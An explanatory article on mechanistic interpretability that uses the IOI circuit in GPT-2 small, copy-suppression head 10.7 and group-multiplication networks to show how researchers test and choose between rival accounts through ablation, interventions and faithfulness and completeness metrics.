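# How interpretability research chooses between competing mechanistic accounts of the same component

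## Components, mechanistic accounts and what makes two accounts rivals

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs, by examining and altering its internal parts. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they don't write these algorithms, because training sets the network's parameters, often billions of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled program. The parameters correspond to the binary code, and the network's intermediate values, called activations, correspond to the program's memory. A researcher can read all of these values exactly, change any of them and rerun the network, but nothing in the network corresponds to variable names or comments.

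Researchers have to name the parts of a network themselves, and sometimes they choose different names. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two analyses of the same algorithmic task, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, which proposed contradictory mechanisms although each looked valid on its own. Settling such a dispute requires a shared vocabulary for the parts of a network and a way to tell whether two accounts contradict each other or describe the same mechanism in different words.

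### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputes concern transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

At each token position the network carries a long vector of numbers, the **residual stream**. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it twice, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some normalisation steps,

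$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because layers only ever add, the final stream is a sum: the starting vector plus one contribution from every head and every MLP layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as central to the whole enterprise, since it lets researchers credit parts of the result to single components.

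An **attention head** moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" a token when the weight on that token is large. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices determine what the head writes, so a full description of a head has to cover both pairs. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer. "Head 10.7" means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

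An **MLP layer** works on each position separately. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ maps the stream to a much longer vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry alone (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back. Each entry of the long vector is a **neuron**. One row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and one column of $W_2$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

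After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into **logits**, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. When a task has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, researchers often track the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's.

### Circuits, features and the tools that extract them

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. In a graph of the whole computation, with components as nodes and the flow of values between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph. Its nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers or smaller units, such as features.

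A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Olah finds the term "surprisingly hard" to define, and objects to counting every function of the input as a feature, because a "car and cat" detector would then qualify as much as a car detector. Features need not correspond to individual neurons, and on the superposition hypothesis a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

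Researchers look for candidate features by training a small extra network called a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE). It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list.

A **transcoder** is similar in form to an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, again through a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE decomposes a vector that the network has already produced.

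### Two ways of interfering with a network

**Ablation** means replacing a component's activation during a run and letting the rest of the network compute with the new value. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a different input.

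An **interchange intervention** uses two inputs, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records an activation, then runs the network on the base with that activation pasted in at the same place. The paper's example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

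In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "false". Suppose the first pair in the source input does not match. If a group of neurons encodes whether the first pair matches, replacing its activation in the base run with its activation from the source run should flip the output to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that are correct.

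A resample ablation and an interchange intervention can be the same edit. The researcher uses an ablation to measure how much of the behaviour survives, but uses an interchange intervention to test whether the model produces a specific new output that the account predicts.

### The indirect object task

Researchers have since tried out many of their tests on an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this form, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

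Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups that finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" back to the first and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the *name mover heads* attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary". Two *negative name mover heads*, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Of the three minor groups, *previous token heads* and *induction heads* together provide a second way to detect the repeated name, and *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when researchers ablate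 the regular name movers. The circuit includes only attention heads; Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLP layers to later work.

### What an account consists of

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires any mechanistic explanation to state *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network each piece of it sits. In this account of IOI, the algorithm is the three steps, and the location is the set of heads and the token positions where they act.

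To specify the "where", an account needs both a list of parts and an alignment map, a rule that translates activation patterns into values of the algorithm's variables ("above this threshold, the neuron means yes"). Méloux and colleagues call a map consistent if running the network one step and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm one step. Wang and colleagues built their account by locating heads first and interpreting them afterwards, while other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place where it fits.

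A mechanistic account has to say where in the model its algorithm is carried out, because many different algorithms produce the same outputs, and an algorithm with no location only summarises behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Mechanistic accounts are meant to be faithful in the second sense.

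### When two accounts are rivals

Two accounts are rivals if they describe the same component and the same behaviour at the same level of detail and cannot both be true. They may propose different algorithms, or agree on the algorithm but disagree about its location.

One of the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues trained provides a clear example of two accounts that disagree about location. The network computes XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for this checks whether the bits are "not both 1" and whether they are "both 0", then outputs 1 if the first holds and the second fails. On one account, a neuron P in the first hidden layer does the "not both 1" check and another neuron in that layer, Q, does the "both 0" check. On the other account, the roles are reversed. Both accounts fit the network's activations through to the output,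 and an exhaustive search found a great many such pairs.

The alignment maps explain how this can happen. P's activation falls into three bands: lowest when both bits are 1, highest when both are 0, and in between when the bits differ. If the researcher draws the line between "no" and "yes" at −0.003, P reads as "not both 1"; at 0.321, it reads as "both 0". For the input 1, 0, the first map gives "yes" and the second gives "no". Both accounts assign a single yes-or-no variable to each neuron, so at most one can be right. P may well hold a variable with three values, but that is a third account, and accepting it means giving up the other two.

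Many apparent disagreements are milder than this because the accounts describe a system at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. "GPT-2 small picks the name that is not the subject" and "GPT-2 small drops the repeated name and outputs the other" are at different levels, so both can be true. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly regard neurons, features and circuits as descriptions at different scales that do not exclude one another. Such descriptions conflict only when someone also claims that one of these is the right unit for explaining a given behaviour.

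Accounts can also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Wang and colleagues labelled head 10.7 a negative name mover. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later studied the same head on ordinary web text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering the logit for "love" makes "war" more likely. A version of the head that keeps only this mechanism preserves 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

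The older label is still correct. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so copy suppression lowers the logit of "Mary", as Wang and colleagues observed. The narrow account is the wide one applied to a single kind of sentence. The two would become rivals if a defender of the narrow account added that the head suppresses names whether or not anything upstream predicts them. The evidence on that point favours the wide account, because McDougall and colleagues found that the output of the name movers entirely governs the negative heads on IOI.

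### Three criteria for deciding

Where the clash is real, researchers rely mainly on three criteria.

- **Faithfulness under ablation:** are the parts in the account enough to produce the behaviour? Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and compare the output with that of the full model.
- **Correct prediction of interventions:** do those parts do the jobs that the account assigns to them? This takes up a distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between showing that a component matters and showing what it does, and IIA is the usual measure.
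- **Compression:** which account explains more for its length? Its measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state the account plus the bits needed to correct its errors.

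## Writing two accounts so that they predict different things

None of these criteria helps if both accounts predict the same results. Researchers therefore first have to write each account in enough detail that the two predict different results for some measurement. For example, researchers have described head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in two ways, one based on IOI sentences and the other on ordinary text.

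### Showing that a component matters and showing what it does

Wang and colleagues found the head by *path patching*. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced what the head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This widened the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", so the head normally reduces the model's preference for the right answer, "Mary".

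That finding fits several accounts of what the head does. The gap would also widen if the head normally raised the logit of "John", or if it shrank every large logit regardless of the word. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. In their example from neuroscience, silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so it did not isolate what the region does. To identify a component's role, they want researchers to state the operation and derive from it where an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same.

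Wang and colleagues simulated head 10.7 attending fully to a single name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits fell most, compared with 12% for an average head. So the head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The test left open why the head attends to "Mary" and whether it treats names differently from other tokens.

### From description to prediction

The steps below turn the two descriptions of head 10.7 into accounts that can fail.

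1. Fix the behaviour and the inputs. The behaviour here is next-token prediction. IOI sentences alone will not do as inputs, since both accounts expect the head to lower "Mary" there. McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.
2. Describe the component at the same grain in both accounts. Both accounts of 10.7 concern the whole head and what it adds directly to the logits, and McDougall and colleagues checked that most of its effect on the model's prediction error travels by that direct route. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis, which evidence from larger or smaller units can overturn.
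3. Write out the algorithm and its location. Copy suppression has three steps: prediction by earlier layers, then attention and suppression by head 10.7. Its rival is the names-only account, which is the IOI description plus the clause that the head lowers names whatever earlier layers predict. Wang and colleagues never claimed this much, and they saw early signs of similar behaviour on other tasks.
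4. Look for an input or an intervention on which the accounts disagree.
5. Say beforehand which result would count against which account, cut-offs included. If the head's weights lowered only names, copy suppression would be wrong. If they lowered most of the vocabulary, the names-only account would be.

The table shows what each of the two accounts predicts for four tests by McDougall and colleagues. The researchers did not design the tests to compare the accounts, so the names-only predictions are a reconstruction.

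| Test | Names-only account | Copy suppression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On IOI sentences, replace the name movers' signal to the head with one from unrelated names | The head still prefers "Mary" | The preference disappears | Attention to "Mary" exceeds attention to "John" by only 0.08 |
| Simulate full attention to each token in the vocabulary | The head lowers names only | The head lowers nearly every token | The token is among the ten most lowered for 84.7% of the vocabulary |
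| Simulate a prediction of each token in turn | Attention does not follow the prediction | The head attends most to the predicted token | True for 95.7% of the vocabulary |
| Run the model on repeated sequences of random tokens | No systematic effect | The head lowers the token that would continue the repeat | The strongest such effect of any head in the model |

The names-only account fails all four. The attention result needed a control because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a head that only matched similar vectors could appear to follow predictions. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with the vector the model uses to represent a token it has read, and the match was much weaker. They also found exceptions to the suppression among function words such as "of", "the" and "their", on which the head has the least effect.

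A simulation from the weights shows what a head would do in idealised conditions, so the researchers also looked at real text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had its greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, a token from earlier in the text met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head acted, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the text mentions cocaine and the earlier layers predict "cocaine" again. The head lowers that prediction, which makes the correct word, "alcohol", more likely.

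### Why deleting the head would not settle it

Deleting head 10.7 and measuring the damage, which none of these tests does, could easily mislead because later parts of a network often compensate for a deletion. Researchers call this *self-repair*. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though those heads write the answer in the intact model.

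Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the phenomenon by comparing two changes. One is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation. The other is the change in the head's *direct effect*, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit without going through any other component. Suppose the direct effect was 0.5 and the ablation removes it, yet the logit falls by only 0.2. Then

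$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

Researchers have found self-repair on ordinary text in language models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. Self-repair for a single head varied widely between tokens and sometimes overcompensated, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by a standard factor.

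The causes of self-repair also vary. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found one attention layer compensating for another even in models trained without it. Some self-repair requires no other component to change its behaviour. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

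Copy suppression also causes some of the self-repair. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues credit these two heads with 39% of the self-repair in that experiment. The backup name movers also help restore the logit difference, but they do so by attending more to "Mary" and raising its logit, whereas the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. A researcher who measured only the heads' contributions to the output would see both groups compensating for the loss. Because the groups differ in their attention patterns, an account that names an operation has to predict those patterns correctly too.

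If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches head 11.10 in the next layer, which often suppresses that prediction instead. A small change in the output therefore would not show that head 10.7 does little.

### How much of the head the later account explains

To put a number on their account, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in the head's direct effect except copy suppression. At each position they kept the head's response to only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model at that point predicted most strongly, and replaced its response to the others with averages. Of what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model by KL divergence, $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Mean ablation of the head's whole direct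 effect served as the baseline:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}.$$

This is the source of the 76.9%. Most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes. The figure is 81.1% with that restriction alone and 95.2% with only the restriction on attention.

The 76.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of measure, which is a practical reason to fix the measure in advance. The share is 82% when measured by the net change in prediction error, but only 45% by the absolute size of the change. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues let the head's attention to each token depend only on how strongly the residual stream pointed towards predicting that token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% once they allowed for related words ("prison" after "prisons") and fitted two extra parameters for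 every token in the vocabulary. No other head scored as high as head 10.7 in the original ablation, but the ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so part of the 76.9% must reflect a lenient test.

The account's weakest step concerns attention. On IOI sentences, head 10.7's attention depends slightly less on the part of the name movers' output that points towards predicting "Mary" than on the rest of their output, and McDougall and colleagues could not say what the rest encodes.

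The tests still refute the names-only account, but Wang and colleagues never claimed that the head acts only on names. Their description holds as a special case of copy suppression. Their guess that the head hedges against confident mistakes also remains possible, because McDougall and colleagues found that it reduces the model's overconfidence, though they think this may be a by-product.

### When one task contains several mechanisms

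The procedure can go wrong at the choice of inputs. Automated methods for finding circuits usually score each connection in the model on every example, average the scores over the dataset and keep the connections that score highest. Averaging assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately broke the assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means it performs the same as a model with every circuit component ablated.

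| Circuit from | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it combines them. Of its connections, 15% belong only to the circuit for sums, 55% only to the circuit for boxes, and 28% to both. A researcher who relied on the mixed circuit's high scores would look for a single algorithm, although the circuit runs two.

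The same thing may happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two or with single letters instead of names, and tested whether the circuit for one variant was faithful on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit was faithful on the other variant. Only one circuit was in 86 pairs, and neither was in 7. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that were faithful in both directions.

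The pairs that failed in only one direction are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. A circuit is only a list of parts and connections, so a failure to carry over is evidence about where the computation happens, and two variants could still run the same algorithm in different places. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best candidates for distinct mechanisms, and they include IOI pairs in all three models.

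Smaller differences between inputs can also matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes circuits made of SAE features and largely confirms the head-level account of IOI. But it reports that the mechanism differs subtly between sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and those that begin "When John and Mary", which earlier work had pooled. An account of a single IOI mechanism may therefore be an average over two slightly different ones.

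Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit carried over, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random splits. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right because the results depend heavily on the clustering settings.

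Task labels can also give one mechanism several names. Other researchers had described "anti-induction heads", which lower the logit of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues argue that these heads and the negative name movers both perform copy suppression, but on different inputs.

### A conflict between papers with the same setup

Sometimes two accounts seem to conflict only because the researchers studied different things, and then there is no need to choose between them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe what sounds like such a case, but the three papers involved do not support their description. They write that two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism, and that a third found both partly correct, yet "incomparable due to their experimental methodology".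 *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which studies how much claims about the IOI circuit shift with the analyst's settings, repeats this description.

The three papers study small networks that learn to combine permutations. Given two reorderings of, say, five items, the network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents the permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the neurons sort permutations into blocks called cosets, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to place 5, and that the network works out the answer from the blocks. They state that their experimental setup was identical to that of Chughtai and colleagues. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a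 unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the same task and architecture, so all three papers analysed the same kind of network, though by different methods.

The dispute lacked a test that clearly separated the accounts. According to Stander and colleagues, most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication account fits the coset account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. In one test of their own account's predictions, they replaced the network's nonlinear function, ReLU, with the absolute value, which should make it easier for neurons to signal whether a permutation belongs to a block. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the prediction error fell, which they say the matrix account does not predict. But Wu and colleagues ran the same set of interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same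 direction. An intervention is weak evidence for a mechanism if it gives the same result in a network without that mechanism.

Wu and colleagues attribute the conflict to incomplete accounts. Both earlier papers had found real properties of individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined. But neither paper explained exactly how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues treated the nonlinear step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box. The coset account allows many settings of the weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. Lan and colleagues are right that both accounts were partly correct, but a shared setup could not have prevented the conflict, because the papers already had one. Each account needed to specify the algorithm completely enough to yield a prediction that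 the other would get wrong.

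## Testing accounts by removing the rest of the network

A mechanistic account lists the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, and it implies that the model could still produce the behaviour without the rest. Researchers test this by ablating the rest. They can apply the same test to two rival accounts that list different parts.

### How the test works

Wang and colleagues ran the test on their IOI circuit in 2022 as follows.

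1. They fixed the circuit as 26 attention heads, each at particular positions in the sentence. The duplicate token heads, for example, count only at the second "John".
2. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, and averaged each head's output.
3. They ran the model on IOI sentences and replaced every head output outside the circuit with its average. The heads in the circuit and all the MLP layers still computed normally, from whatever inputs now reached them.
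4. They compared the resulting logit difference with that of the intact model.

The intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit missed this by 0.46, so it kept 87%.

Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the model would score with nothing kept at all. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and much later work therefore use a normalised score:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}.$$

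Here $m$ is the average margin of the right answer, usually the logit difference. It is $m_M$ for the full model, $m_C$ for the circuit, and $m_\varnothing$ for the model with every component ablated.

Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4.0, the fully ablated model by 1.0 and the circuit by 3.4. Then $F = (3.4 - 1.0)/(4.0 - 1.0) = 0.8$. The plain ratio would be $3.4/4.0 = 0.85$, but on that scale an empty circuit would score $1.0/4.0 = 0.25$.

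$F$ can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that lower the right answer, such as head 10.7, its margin might reach 4.6, which gives $F = 1.2$. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, notes that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the parts that help the model do the task, so for them a higher $F$ is better. Others want every part that affects the result, including harmful ones, so for them $F$ should be as close to 1 as possible. The second goal is the right one for comparing rival mechanistic accounts, because an explanation of how the model works has to cover the parts that push against the right answer.

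Circuit size also matters, because the full network always has $F = 1$. Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and average the distance of $F$ from 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this average was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for several of the better methods. A score of 0.9 means little unless the researcher also reports the circuit's size and the score of a random circuit of that size.

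### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues imagined a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score with half of the mechanism. To catch such cases, they required **completeness**: the circuit and the full model should stay similar when researchers remove the same parts from both. For any set $K$ of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score

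$$|m_{C \setminus K} - m_{M \setminus K}|$$

should be small. In the imagined model, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves the circuit empty, but the full model carries on with the twin, so the score is large.

They also required **minimality**, which rules out unnecessary parts. For every part $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the margin noticeably:

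$$|m_{C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})} - m_{C \setminus K}|.$$

The definition includes $K$ because a backup part may contribute nothing until the part it backs up is gone.

The IOI circuit did moderately well on these tests. Wang and colleagues could not check every $K$, so they tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets that a search built head by head to maximize the incompleteness score. The random sets and whole groups gave small scores, but the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Every head passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

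"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. This naive circuit's logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it is better than the published circuit. But removing heads at random or in whole groups showed that it was incomplete, because the full model kept working after removals that disabled the circuit. When the targeted search chose which heads to remove, the naive and published circuits did about equally badly.

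*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique. Completeness would therefore be the better test for choosing between circuits, if researchers had a practical way to measure it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a less computationally demanding test, also called completeness, which ablates the circuit itself and checks that the behaviour disappears. In the imagined model with twin circuits, this test would also detect the missing twin, but it tries only one removal, so it can miss what a search over many sets would find.

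*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models and low-resource languages, shows why removing the proposed circuit is a useful test. In a Llama model, keeping only a control set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved much of the model's accuracy, yet removing the control heads did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper's explanation is that either the model has redundant heads or zeroing the rest also removed heads that interfered.

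Redundancy also affects how researchers find circuits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two interventions. In *noising*, the researcher puts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In *denoising*, the researcher puts activations from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one and looks for what restores it. If a later component needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If it needs only A or B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen and Yang, 2025) attributes incomplete circuits to such "or" arrangements, which standard methods often detect only in part, and proposes running both kinds of intervention.

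### What to put in place of the missing parts

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, and it removes everything a component contributes. But it can disrupt later components that rely on that component's average output as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation.

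Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set, so researchers must choose that set carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved that signal. The average they used still carries the information that a name comes next but no longer indicates a repeat.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one the model produced on another input, which tends to keep the inputs to later components closer to what they usually receive. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it because researchers can control exactly what changes by choosing the other prompt. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can take activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the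 same.

The drawback of resample ablation is that the activations taken from the other input carry that input's answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the whole model ablated, accuracy was about 33% under mean ablation, the same as guessing, but 0% under resample ablation, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

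*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whatever constant keeps the model's loss lowest. A constant can't carry information about the input, so the method still removes the component's information, but it raises the loss less than zero, mean or resample ablation does. The paper concludes that most of the increase under those older methods comes from the disturbance that the replacement causes, so they are poor measures of how much the missing information mattered. The drawback of optimal ablation is that researchers have to fit the constants by training.

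The choice can change which circuit looks best. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) computed $F$ for the published IOI circuit and for circuits from three automated methods. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep.

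| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

When the four circuits are ranked by how close their scores are to 1, the Edge Pruning circuit comes last under mean ablation and first under resampling, while the published circuit falls from second to fourth. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues selected the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resampling. Still, someone could argue for one of these circuits over another by choosing the ablation that favors it.

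Such differences need not be errors. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the circuit can do without the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had judged three automated methods based on resampling imperfect after comparing their circuits with the one that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires for the comparison, and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

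The choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for one who wants only the mechanism that chooses between names. Two accounts that list different parts because they used different ablations explain different behaviours, so they aren't rivals.

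The replacement value may matter less if the experiment accounts for redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads to identify the backup heads in IOI and scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Ranking them by each head's effect when other heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacement rules the paper tried.

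### Heads or connections, and how to measure the output

When a researcher replaces a head's output, every later component receives the new value. Replacing the value passed along a single connection changes only what one later component receives from one earlier component. This takes more computation, but it tests the connections that an account proposes as well as the components.

Miller and colleagues list six such choices and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same ones. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by ablating heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, although this version of the test fits the original hypothesis best. Resample ablation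 gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position rather than only the specified ones. Sentences that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the recipient first.

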